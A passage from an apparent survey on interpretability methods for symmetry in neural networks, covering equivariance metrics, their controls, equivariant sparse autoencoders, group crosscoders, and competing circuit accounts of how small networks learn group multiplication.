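They tried the test on all 65,536 black-and-white images of four by four pixels, after coarsening the filtered images to four values each. A Laplacian filter, which treats all directions alike, scored 1 for rotations by every multiple of 90 degrees. A Sobel filter, which picks out edges in one direction, scored 0.195 for rotations of 90 and 270 degrees but 1 for 180 degrees, which only flips the sign of its output. A measure that checks whether the filtered image rotates with the input would have given a large error for the 180-degree rotation.

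A score of 1 is weaker evidence than it may appear, because any layer that loses no information gets it, trained or not. The layer's activations determine the input, which determines the transformed input and therefore the transformed input's activations. Such a layer has an action in Sun's sense, but the action may be highly nonlinear and need not be the one that the task requires.

Mutual information is also impractical to estimate for real activations, which are continuous and high-dimensional, so Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. To compute it, one centres the activations, tabulates their inner products for every pair of inputs, does the same for the transformed inputs, and takes the cosine similarity of the two tables. If ρ(g) is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, the tables are identical and CKA is 1. Every representation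 of a finite or compact group is orthogonal in some basis, but a trained network need not use that basis. Schlesinger and colleagues assume that it approximately does.

The measures were compared on networks that process point clouds, including one with exact rotational equivariance built in. For both scores below, zero would mean perfect symmetry.

| Network | Lie-derivative score | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
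| Exactly equivariant | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained on rotated data | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Trained without rotated data | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The Lie-derivative score ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained network first. The calculation used the wrong group action for the equivariant network's features, so it counted their correct response as an error. With the right action, the derivative would have been zero. The untrained network scored well because its features barely responded to the input. Its gradient was over 700 times smaller than those of the other networks.

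The main experiments covered six tasks: recognising images, colouring them, and predicting fluid flow and material stress, each on both grids and point clouds. The image datasets were CIFAR-10, STL-10 and MNIST-Font. Schlesinger and colleagues trained convolutional networks, U-Nets, vision transformers and perceptrons on grids, and perceptrons, multilayer perceptrons, PointNets and Set Transformers on point clouds. None of these networks had rotational equivariance built in, and they trained each combination ten times. Training on rotated examples raised the final layer's CKA on most tasks. Colouring was the exception, perhaps because it depends more on texture than on position.

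CKA can miss equivariance errors caused by aliasing, which the Lie derivative detects well. When Schlesinger and colleagues crudely downsampled the features of an equivariant network, aliasing raised the true equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217. Blurring first reduced the error to 0.153. CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout, because small distortions of every feature hardly change which inputs resemble each other. *SEIS* (2026) also doesn't require the action to be specified, and it gives separate scores for equivariance and invariance. Schlesinger and colleagues found that it indicates a loss of equivariance even when a rotation correctly mixes a layer's channels as well as moving features around the image.

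### Outputs near zero

A model that outputs zero for every input is perfectly invariant and equivariant, so its equivariance error is zero. Domina and colleagues saw a model approach this in practice when they trained it to predict a finely varying component of molecules' electron density, which its architecture could hardly represent. The equivariance error fell while the prediction error stayed flat. The ratio of the predictions' norm to the targets' norm also fell towards zero, so the model was only learning to output zero. The equivariance error on its own would have looked like progress in learning the symmetry.

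Dividing the equivariance error A by the typical size of the output corrects for the output's scale, but not for a large constant added to every output. If the four outputs in the C4 example were a thousand times smaller, A would fall to 0.0017 but would still be 17 percent of the typical output. Adding 990 to each original output leaves A at 1.73 and reduces the ratio to 0.17 percent, although the model handles rotation no better. For this reason, before computing character projections of the energy, Domina and colleagues subtracted the large part that depends only on which atoms are present. A more general remedy is to compare A with how much the output varies between inputs.

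### Symmetry that was there before training

Sun's colour experiment shows how much of a symmetry score can come from the input and the architecture. Sun drew six shapes in four poses and 72 hues, spaced evenly around the colour circle, and ran them through YOLO11n, a small object detector. For each shape, Sun averaged a layer's activations over the poses, subtracted their mean over all hues, and split the remainder into harmonics. The nth harmonic completes n cycles as the hue goes once around the circle. The score is the share of the squared norm in the first two harmonics. It is in effect a character projection for the group of hue rotations, with the invariant part left out.

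At an early layer, the untrained network scored 0.976 and the trained one 0.868. Deeper in the network, the scores were 0.975 and 0.661. The score measures how smoothly the activations follow a change of hue. A high score doesn't show that a network has learned anything about colour, because the average colour of the raw pixels already scores 0.950. A network with random weights preserves much of that smoothness, while training an object detector appears to distort it. A linear probe also predicted the hue of unfamiliar shapes more accurately from the untrained network's early layer, with a median error of 1.5 degrees against 6.9 for the trained network. Sun used a single random seed for each network, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the raw-pixel score is enough to rule out treating 0.868 as a learned symmetry.

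An untrained network can look more or less symmetric than a trained one, depending on the measure, the data and the architecture. In the point-cloud comparison, the untrained network was by far the least symmetric by CKA. Correcting for this difference requires running the untrained network as a baseline.

### Controls

Every symmetry measurement should come with an untrained baseline and, where possible, the same measurement on the raw inputs. It should also include the size of the output and how much it varies between inputs, to detect whether the output has collapsed to zero or to a constant.

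Measures that compare two sets of activations also need a shuffled control, in which the researcher pairs each input with the transformed copy of a different input. When Schlesinger and colleagues used the raw four-by-four images at full resolution, the mutual information was 16 bits for both correct and shuffled pairs. Every image is unique, so any pairing is one-to-one, and the score does not measure symmetry.

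A network with exact equivariance built in is also a useful check, because its true equivariance error is zero. Without such a network, the Lie-derivative score's misleading ranking might have gone unnoticed.

The transformation can also introduce errors. Rotating a pixel image by anything other than a quarter turn requires interpolation, which slightly distorts the image. Schlesinger and colleagues measured this distortion and found that 1 − CKA was about 0.00012 for raw pixels, compared with 0.00037 for their network's features. Both values vanished on finer grids, so the apparent asymmetry at those angles came from the sampling. Molecules and finite groups have an advantage over photographs here, because a computer can rotate atomic coordinates to within rounding error and multiply group elements exactly.

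A matrix fitted to stand in for an unknown action has to do better than leaving the activations unchanged, and the test should include the network's behaviour. Sun found that a random orthogonal matrix had the best geometric score of any candidate at 15 of 42 places in four vision networks. At all 42, inserting it moved the network's output further from the correct one than leaving the activations unchanged did.

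Finally, the result holds only for the kind of input the researcher used. Gruver and colleagues found that image classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images unlike anything in the training set.

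## Testing sparse autoencoders and other feature dictionaries

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent values z₁, …, z_m, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that latent's direction in the dictionary and adds up the results. Apart from a constant offset, this gives the reconstruction x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m. Standard training, as Korznikov and colleagues describe it, adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

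‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

over a large sample of activations. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second pushes latent values towards zero, and λ sets the balance. A common variant called TopK instead keeps only the k largest latent values on each input. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activations have dimensions, often 16 to 64 times as many.

This objective doesn't refer to the concepts a network uses, but researchers hope that a dictionary that can reconstruct the activations from only a few latents at a time must contain the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 planted directions of which about 20 were active at once. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered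 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstructions captured about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common features.

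An SAE may miss features because they are rare in its training data, which complicates any test based on symmetry. For example, if upright bars are common in the training images and horizontal bars are rare, the SAE may miss the horizontal ones. A fair test has to train the SAE on every orientation equally often.

### One concept, several directions

Suppose a layer carries a linear action ρ, and the direction d represents an upright bar. Rotating the image by g changes d to ρ(g)d. A latent has one fixed direction, so it can't represent both unless they coincide. The number of latents a concept needs therefore depends on how many distinct versions of it the group produces.

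By the orbit-stabiliser rule, the number of distinct images of an input x is the size of the group divided by the size of x's stabiliser, the subgroup of transformations that leave x unchanged. Two transformations g and h turn x into the same image exactly when h⁻¹g leaves x unchanged, which means that g and h belong to the same coset of the stabiliser. Each distinct image therefore corresponds to one coset, and every coset is the same size as the stabiliser.

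| Shape | Members of D4 that leave it unchanged | Versions under D4 | Versions under C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus sign | All eight | 8/8 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Bar | Identity, half turn, two reflections | 8/4 = 2 | 4/2 = 2 |
| L with equal arms | Identity, one diagonal reflection | 8/2 = 4 | 4/1 = 4 |
| L with unequal arms | Identity | 8/1 = 8 | 4/1 = 4 |

These counts are upper limits for a correct dictionary, because a network that has learned to ignore orientation uses one direction for all eight versions of the L.

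Single neurons in image classifiers follow the same pattern. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, examined InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier with no built-in rotational symmetry. They found ten rotated copies of a curve detector, spread over 360 degrees. Line detectors repeat after 180 degrees, and detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90. Colour-contrast neurons respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating such a detector by 180 degrees swaps its two hues, and so does shifting both hues halfway around the colour circle, so doing both leaves the detector unchanged. A family with eight orientations and eight hues would therefore have 32 distinct members instead of 64. The real families are less regular, and some are missing rotated copies.

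Ordinary SAE training favours separate latents for separate orientations. In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, the first version of their paper on shape images, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) point out that the sparsest solution uses one latent per transformation. Only one of these latents needs to be active at a time, but larger groups require larger dictionaries.

No finite dictionary is enough for a continuous group. Suppose an SAE must reconstruct an arrow of length 1 in a plane using a single active latent, with an error of at most 0.1. If k latent directions are evenly spaced around the circle, the worst error is sin(π/k), so the SAE needs 32 latents. In three dimensions, each latent covers only about a quarter of one percent of the sphere of directions, so the SAE needs at least about 400. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*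 (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that the number grows exponentially with the dimension of the feature. Latents used for more angles of one feature are unavailable for other features, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how such features affect the gains from enlarging an SAE.

An SAE can preserve a feature even when it spreads that feature over many latents. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes an SAE trained on synthetic data containing spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. No single latent covered a whole curved shape, but a group of latents could reconstruct one. A researcher who inspects latents one at a time would see only fragments of the shape.

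### Building the group into the SAE

Most SAE research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation vector is a sparse sum of feature directions. Erdogan and Lucic modify the hypothesis for data with symmetries. They choose one member of each orbit as the canonical input x, for example the upright version of an image. The activations of x are a sparse sum as before, and a matrix then carries the sum to the orientation in which the image actually appears:

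ψ(gᵖx) ≈ Mᵖ(z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m).

Here g is a quarter turn, p is the number of quarter turns, and M is a learned matrix that takes the place of ρ(g). A triangle now needs one latent instead of four. The first version of the paper covered only groups generated by a single element, such as C4. The revised version, *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, also covers D4, using a second matrix R for a reflection.

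Erdogan and Lucic fit M separately from the SAE, by minimising the squared difference between Mᵖψ(x) and ψ(gᵖx). They start from the identity matrix, so M fits perfectly from the beginning if the layer is already invariant. The SAE itself is a TopK design with an ordinary linear decoder. Its encoder has two layers, because a linear encoder may fail to become invariant. The revised version compares three ways to train for invariance:

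- The canonical loss requires the SAE to output the activations of the canonical input, whichever orientation it receives.
- The latent-invariance loss requires the latent values to be the same for every orientation.
- The output-invariance loss requires the reconstructions to be the same, but the latents behind them may differ.

This design forces the SAE to be close to invariant, and a two-layer encoder has some capacity to compute invariance itself. An invariant latent may therefore come from the encoder's own computation rather than from a feature of the network. The design doesn't force the network's activations to be exactly equivariant, since M can only fit whatever relation exists.

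### Recovering planted features

Erdogan and Lucic first tested the method on artificial activations, where they knew the features exactly. They placed 8, 16, 18 or 32 features in a 16-dimensional space. Each feature had an orbit of 4 transformed versions, and in further runs the orbits had 8, 16 or 32.

They scored feature recovery, detection and reconstruction. Feature recovery pairs each planted direction with a different dictionary direction and averages the cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Detection measures how well a probe identifies when a planted feature is active, using only one or four latents. Its F1 score combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of active cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. They measured reconstruction by mean squared error.

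The equivariant SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs but recovered and detected the planted features better. Their advantage was largest for detection from a single latent. They also beat ordinary SAEs with many more latents, so extra capacity alone did not eliminate the advantage.

In the main experiments, the canonical versions of different features were nearly perpendicular, which made the task easier. Erdogan and Lucic repeated the test with randomly chosen canonical versions. The results below are for the latent-invariance loss, averaged over five runs.

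| Planted features | Recovery | Detection, one latent | Detection, four latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.636 | 0.930 | 0.096 |
| 16 | 0.878 | 0.729 | 0.842 | 0.095 |
| 18 | 0.861 | 0.678 | 0.841 | 0.094 |
| 32 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.630 | 0.093 |

When the features outnumbered the dimensions two to one, recovery fell only moderately but detection fell sharply. The SAE found roughly the right directions but often misidentified when they were active. Reconstruction error did not reflect this failure and was lowest in the row with the worst detection. Chance similarity also inflates the recovery scores, because there are so few dimensions. Among 32 random directions in 16 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

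### Shapes, galaxies and blood cells

The image experiments used trained networks, whose true features nobody knows. Erdogan and Lucic could measure how well M predicts the effect of a rotation, and how useful the SAE's features are to a probe.

The shape dataset places one of eight shapes in each quarter of an image. Two of the three networks used with it are small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and the other is convolutional. The third network is a vision transformer that other researchers had trained on photographs. For real scientific images, Erdogan and Lucic used Zoobot, trained on about a million galaxy images, and DinoBloom, trained on over 380,000 images of single blood cells.

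The fit of M is its R², the share of variance in the rotated images' activations that it predicts. The baseline replaces M with the identity matrix, which assumes that rotation leaves the activations unchanged. The last column below gives the share of the baseline's error that M removes, calculated from the two R² scores.

| Network, under C4 | Identity baseline | Learned M | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
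| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| MLP autoencoder | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Zoobot (galaxies) | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| DinoBloom (blood cells) | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

In the two small autoencoders, one matrix accounts for nearly all of a rotation's effect. The scores for the other networks are almost as high, but much of that comes from activations that hardly change. In both scientific networks, M explains less than half of the change that does occur. The rest may be nonlinear or depend on information the layer has discarded. The results for D4 were similar, with scores of 0.951 for Zoobot and 0.888 for DinoBloom.

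Erdogan and Lucic posed 180 yes-or-no questions about the shape images, such as whether a triangle is present, or present in a given orientation, position or both. By the orbit-stabiliser rule, two of the shapes have two distinct orientations and the other six have four, which gives 2 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 28 orientation questions. For each question, they reconstructed the activations using only the few latents that differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a probe on these reconstructions. The F1 scores below are for D4 with four active latents per input, averaged over the three networks. The last column shows the best of the three invariance losses.

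| Question | Latents kept | Ordinary SAE | Wide ordinary SAE | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 1 | 0.355 | 0.339 | 0.443 |
| Is the shape present? | 16 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.779 |
| Is it in this orientation? | 1 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.480 |
| Is it in this orientation? | 16 | 0.432 | 0.383 | 0.741 |
| Is it in this position? | 1 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Is it in this position? | 16 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 0.410 |

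An equivariant SAE had the best score in 79 of 80 comparisons. The exception was a position question with 16 latents, where the wide ordinary SAE scored 0.639 and the best equivariant SAE scored 0.599.

The large gaps on orientation are difficult to interpret. Every shape in a canonical image has its standard orientation, so a shape's orientation depends only on how the whole image was transformed. The equivariant SAE's output contains the factor Mᵖ, which requires p to compute. If p comes from the known rotation, the output already contains the orientation, while an ordinary SAE has to extract it from the activations. The scores fit this explanation. With the latent-invariance loss and one latent, the equivariant SAE scored 0.441 for the shape alone and 0.480 for the shape in a given orientation, while the ordinary SAE's score fell from 0.355 to 0.039.

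Asking whether a shape is present avoids this problem because the answer is invariant. On that question, the equivariant SAE led by 0.09 with one latent, but by only about 0.015 over the wide SAE with 16 latents. The advantage is real but modest, and lies mostly in how compactly the dictionary stores the concept.

The two-layer encoder might also have caused part of the advantage. The first version of the paper tested this with an ordinary SAE that had the same encoder. This SAE did better than SAEs with a linear encoder, and it matched the equivariant SAE when 32 latents were active, but not when only 8 or 16 were. In the revised experiments, all the SAEs had two-layer encoders.

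The tests on scientific images used only invariant labels (four classes of galaxy and 18 types of blood cell) and probed the latents directly, without M. Equivariant SAEs gave the most accurate probes on both datasets, and on galaxies these probes matched those trained on the network's full activations once enough latents were available. Of the three invariance losses, the latent-invariance loss was the worst on galaxies and the best on blood cells. The symmetry group was the same for both datasets, so a researcher could not have used it to choose the best loss in advance.

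### Reconstruction against usefulness

Ordinary SAEs reconstructed the galaxy and blood-cell activations best, but their features were less useful for probing. Among the equivariant SAEs on galaxies, the loss that gave the best reconstructions also gave the worst probes. On the two small shape autoencoders, however, the equivariant SAEs tended to have both better reconstructions and better probes.

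A short proof in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that autoencoders with different dictionaries can produce identical reconstructions. If a linear autoencoder's dictionary directions are perpendicular unit vectors forming the columns of a matrix W, its latent values are z = Wᵀx and its reconstruction of x is WWᵀx. Rotating the dictionary within the space it spans replaces W with WQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. The reconstruction becomes WQQᵀWᵀx, which is unchanged because QQᵀ is the identity, but the latent values become Qᵀz. A probe that reads all the latents can undo the rotation and loses nothing, but one limited to a few latents can lose a great deal, since a concept that occupied one latent may now be spread over many. Sparsity rules out many such rotations in a real SAE, but the results on planted features show that it doesn't reliably select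 the right dictionary.

With symmetric data, an SAE that discards an image's orientation reconstructs less accurately but frees latents for questions that don't depend on orientation, such as the type of galaxy. In the first version of the shape experiments, probes on the equivariant SAE's latents alone did worse on questions about orientation and position. "More useful" therefore means more useful for questions whose answers are invariant.

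Probe scores are also an imperfect measure of whether a dictionary is correct. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compared them with true feature recovery on planted data. When the probe used four latents, the scores ranked SAEs roughly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.76 for concepts the dictionary could represent. With 16 latents, the scores could not distinguish between good SAEs, because nearly every SAE exceeded 99 percent accuracy on single features even though true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

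One-latent probing also barely distinguishes trained SAEs from the partly random ones that Korznikov and colleagues used as baselines. The best baseline scored 0.69, and a fully trained SAE scored 0.72. In a test of whether editing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone, a baseline that kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above scored 0.73, and the trained SAE scored 0.72. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. The probing score still carries some information, because the trained SAEs' lead was statistically significant in 21 of 30 comparisons. But a gain of a few hundredths on blood cells or galaxies would need to be checked against the same random baselines before it counted as evidence of better features.

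### Group crosscoders

An earlier method, the group crosscoder, gives the dictionary a separate entry for every transformation. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that reconstructs several sets of activations, such as those of several layers, from one set of latents. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) instead uses one layer's activations on all the transformed copies of an image.

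The group, which Gorton calls D32, has 32 members: 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and 16 reflections. The layer was mixed3b of InceptionV1, the last of the early layers that Olah's team had studied by hand. For each image, Gorton sampled ten positions, favouring those with large activations, and followed each position through the rotations and reflections. A circular mask kept the edges of the image out of the sample.

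The encoder computes latents from the activations for the untransformed image alone, and the decoder must use them to predict the activations for all 32 copies. Each latent therefore has a dictionary vector made of 32 blocks, one for each transformation, and rotating a feature rearranges its blocks. To compare two latents, Gorton took the highest cosine similarity between one latent's vector and any such rearrangement of the other's, so that a curve detector and its rotated copy count as the same feature.

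The latents, plotted in two dimensions using this similarity, formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah and colleagues had proposed, such as curves and lines. One cluster of divots and corners ran from angular to rounded shapes. The plot for an ordinary SAE on the same layer showed less separation between families, but that plot used plain cosine similarity, which treats rotated copies as different features. Some of the crosscoder's clearer grouping must therefore come from the similarity measure, and the comparison does not show how much.

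The blocks within a single latent are better evidence. A curve detector's blocks matched only after a full turn, while a line detector's also matched after a half turn. The training objective does not distinguish lines from curves, and the result agrees with both the orbit-stabiliser rule and the earlier study of single neurons.

The main practical drawback is that each latent needs 32 blocks here and would need more for a larger group, whereas the matrices M and R don't grow with the group.

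### Which tests remain fair

If a method is given the symmetry group as an input, recovering that group doesn't show that the method can discover it. The equivariant SAE is trained on labelled rotations with a loss that rewards invariance, so invariant latents are expected. Training also pushes M⁴ to act like the identity on the activations, because four quarter turns restore the image and one term of the loss compares M⁴ψ(x) with the activations of the restored image. Checking afterwards that M⁴ acts this way is therefore very little evidence that the method discovered the symmetry.

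The planted features only partly avoid this objection. They are a true ground truth, but they follow the same modified hypothesis that the equivariant SAE assumes. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that every SAE design detects only the concepts that fit its built-in assumptions. A harder test would plant some features that do not transform under the supplied group, or that transform nonlinearly, and check whether the method wrongly assigns them a symmetry. On a real network, a researcher can scramble the orbits so that the "rotations" of an image are unrelated images. M should then predict no better than a baseline that ignores the input.

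Correct results about properties that the group does not determine can also count in the method's favour. The group D4 allows orbits of one, two, four or eight members, and a feature's orbit size depends on what it detects. A researcher can draw bars and L-shapes, whose stabilisers are known, and check whether the latents that respond to them have orbits no larger than 2, 4 or 8, depending on the shape. Gorton's contrast between lines and curves is a small example of this check. Another check is to fit the matrix M on some shapes and test it on others, since the group does not guarantee that one matrix will work for both.

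All of these tests should include an untrained network as a baseline. If an equivariant SAE finds equally good features in a network with random weights, its success comes from the images and the SAE's own training rather than from anything the network learned.

The cleanest test uses an SAE with no information about the group built in. The researcher trains it on all orientations equally often, then checks whether the dictionary contains ρ(g)d for each of its directions d. Gorton outlines a version that doesn't require ρ, but reports no results. It records how strongly each latent responds to every transformed copy of every image, then looks for latents whose records match after rearrangement. Olah and colleagues describe the equivalent check for neurons, which is to rotate the images that activate one curve detector and see whether the others respond in turn.

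Random dictionaries would almost certainly fail this test, although they do well on the usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. However, every dictionary passes if the layer is already nearly invariant, because ρ(g)d is then almost the same as d. The vision transformer in the shape experiments is close to this case, with an identity baseline of 0.950, so the test should cover only the part of the activations that changes under rotation.

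In most networks ρ is estimated, so a mismatch could come from an error in either the estimate or the SAE. A network with built-in equivariance avoids this ambiguity. Olah and colleagues trained a classifier in which half of the neurons had 16 exact rotated copies. It classified images poorly, but it developed curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. In the equivariant half of such a network, rotating a feature exchanges known neurons, so a researcher can calculate every ρ(g)d exactly and count how many an ordinary SAE has found.

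## Testing circuit explanations on networks that multiply group elements

A circuit explanation must describe the steps of a computation as well as the features, so it is a stronger claim than a feature dictionary. Small networks that multiply group elements are good for testing such explanations because researchers can check every possible input.

The network takes two elements a and b of a finite group, scores every element of the group, and outputs the highest-scoring one, which should be the product ab. In S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five items, there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs to multiply. Researchers train the network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. It usually memorises the training pairs first and gets the others right only much later, often suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

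Most of the experiments use a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron looks up a number L(a) for a and a number R(b) for b, and its activation is ReLU(L(a) + R(b)). The score of a candidate answer c is a weighted sum of these activations, with weights that depend on c. This design does not encode the group, so any group structure in the lookup tables must come from training.

### Modular addition

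In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network adds numbers modulo 113, which form the cyclic group C113. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) restated the result in terms of irreducible representations (irreps).

The network had placed the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/113, and the lookup tables contained cos(ωa) and sin(ωa). The hidden layer contained the cosine and sine of ω(a + b), and the score of c was a sum of terms cos(ω(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies. Each term is largest when c is the right answer. At any single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores within 0.2 percent of the right one. The closest wrong answers vary with k, so adding up a few frequencies widens the gap.

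Rotation of a plane by ωa is a two-dimensional real irrep of C113, and its trace is 2cos(ωa). The waves in the network are therefore the characters of the group.

Even here, more than one circuit is possible. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that later researchers distinguished two, the "clock" that Nanda's team had described and a "pizza". According to *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), if a network adds the two inputs' waves before applying ReLU, the score at each frequency is proportional to |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c)). The first factor is close to zero when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, so the network needs other frequencies to handle those pairs.

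*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such different circuits can still share one abstract algorithm. Each neuron is positive on an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on that neuron's circle, and the network finds the answer by intersecting these sets. The cosets can only be approximate in C113 because 113 is prime, so the group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, whose cosets are too trivial to help.

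### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses an irrep ρ with matrices of size d × d:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character χ(abc⁻¹).

The right answer always gets the top score. If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is d, the dimension of ρ. The eigenvalues of every ρ(g) have absolute value 1, so no trace can exceed d, and only the identity matrix reaches it. No other answer ties with the right one if ρ gives every group element a different matrix. A network can also run the algorithm on several irreps at once and add up the scores.

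*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this algorithm has been proven correct, while the evidence that trained networks use it is empirical. The dispute that followed was only about whether trained networks use the algorithm.

### Intersecting cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on S5 and S6, the 720 permutations of six items, and concluded that the network doesn't multiply matrices.

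The simplest circuit tracks parity. A permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps of two items to produce it. The even permutations form a subgroup, and the odd ones are its other coset. The parities of a and b determine the parity of ab, so a couple of neurons can rule out half of the candidates for ab.

No other proper subgroup of S5, apart from the trivial one, is this convenient, because the coset of a and the coset of b do not in general determine the coset of ab. The network therefore uses pairs of related subgroups to answer narrower questions of the form "Does ab send item i to position j?" The permutations that do so form a coset. If b acts first, ab sends i to j exactly when b sends i to the same place from which a sends an item to j. The circuit works as follows:

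1. Assign a different number to each place.
2. Look up the number of the place that a sends to j, and subtract the number of the place to which b sends i.
3. If the difference is not zero, ab does not send i to j, so lower the score of every candidate that does.
4. Do this for every i and j. Only ab escapes every penalty.

A ReLU neuron responds only to positive differences, so Stander and colleagues describe additional neurons, with other signs, that cover negative differences. There are 25 such questions in S5. The numbers in their example are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

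### Both algorithms on three items

S3, the group of six permutations of three items, is small enough to work through by hand. It is the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, and its two-dimensional irrep describes how each permutation moves the triangle's plane. The identity has trace 2. Each swap of two items is a reflection, with trace 0. The two 3-cycles are rotations by 120 degrees in opposite directions, each with trace 2cos(120°) = −1.

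Let b swap 1 and 2, and let a send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Applying b and then a swaps 1 and 3, so the right answer is that swap.

For the coset algorithm, we assign the numbers 1, 0 and −1 to places 1, 2 and 3. To test whether ab sends 2 to 1, the algorithm compares the place that a sends to 1 with the place where b sends 2. These are place 3, with the number −1, and place 1, with the number 1. The difference is −2, so ab does not send 2 to 1, and every candidate that does receives a penalty of 2. When the algorithm tests whether ab sends 1 to 3, the difference is zero because b sends 1 to place 2 and a sends place 2 to 3, so there is no penalty. A candidate's total penalty is the sum over its three placements.

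| Candidate c | abc⁻¹ | Trace | Placements shared with ab | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 3 (correct) | Identity | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | Rotation | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | Rotation | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Identity | Reflection | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | Reflection | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | Reflection | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Both algorithms pick the right answer. Adding the parity irrep would raise the scores of the three swaps by 1 and lower those of the other candidates by 1, which would widen the right answer's lead in the trace scores from 2 to 3.

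In every row, the trace is the number of shared placements minus 1. A network that counted the cosets containing both ab and c, without multiplying any matrices, would therefore produce scores that correlate perfectly with the character.

### Why both accounts fit the same networks

Chughtai and colleagues examined one S5 network in detail. A mixture of two characters explained 84.8 percent of the variance in its scores. One character belonged to the parity irrep and the other to the four-dimensional "standard" irrep, which is the ordinary permutation of five coordinates with the constant part removed. Replacing the scores with this two-character approximation reduced the test loss by 70 percent.

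The lookup tables for a and b consisted almost entirely of the same two irreps. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 used only the standard irrep, 7 used only parity and 2 were never active. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard irrep's ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that depended on a alone or b alone made no difference.

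They found the same pattern in networks, including transformers, trained on seven groups, but which irreps each network used varied with the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights.

A coset circuit would also produce almost all of this. Stander and colleagues proved that the S3 coincidence holds more generally. When the cosets involved correspond to a single irrep, counting shared cosets gives scores that correlate with that irrep's character. Their coset neurons also concentrate on particular irreps, so removing those irreps would damage a coset circuit too. They looked for matrix multiplication in the hidden layer and found none, except for parity, where the matrices are single numbers.

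They also found a pattern that the irrep account did not predict. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, then searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the one whose cosets best matched each neuron's activations. For the vast majority of neurons, the variance within cosets was less than a millionth of the neuron's total variance. When they removed the neurons that lacked this pattern from the S5 networks, 126 of the 128 lost no accuracy.

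Chughtai and colleagues' measurements hint that their explanation was incomplete. In the neurons that used the standard irrep, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variance, while the separate matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 76.7 percent. They showed how ReLU could multiply two numbers in the one-dimensional case, but not how it would multiply two four-by-four matrices.

### Interventions that could not fail

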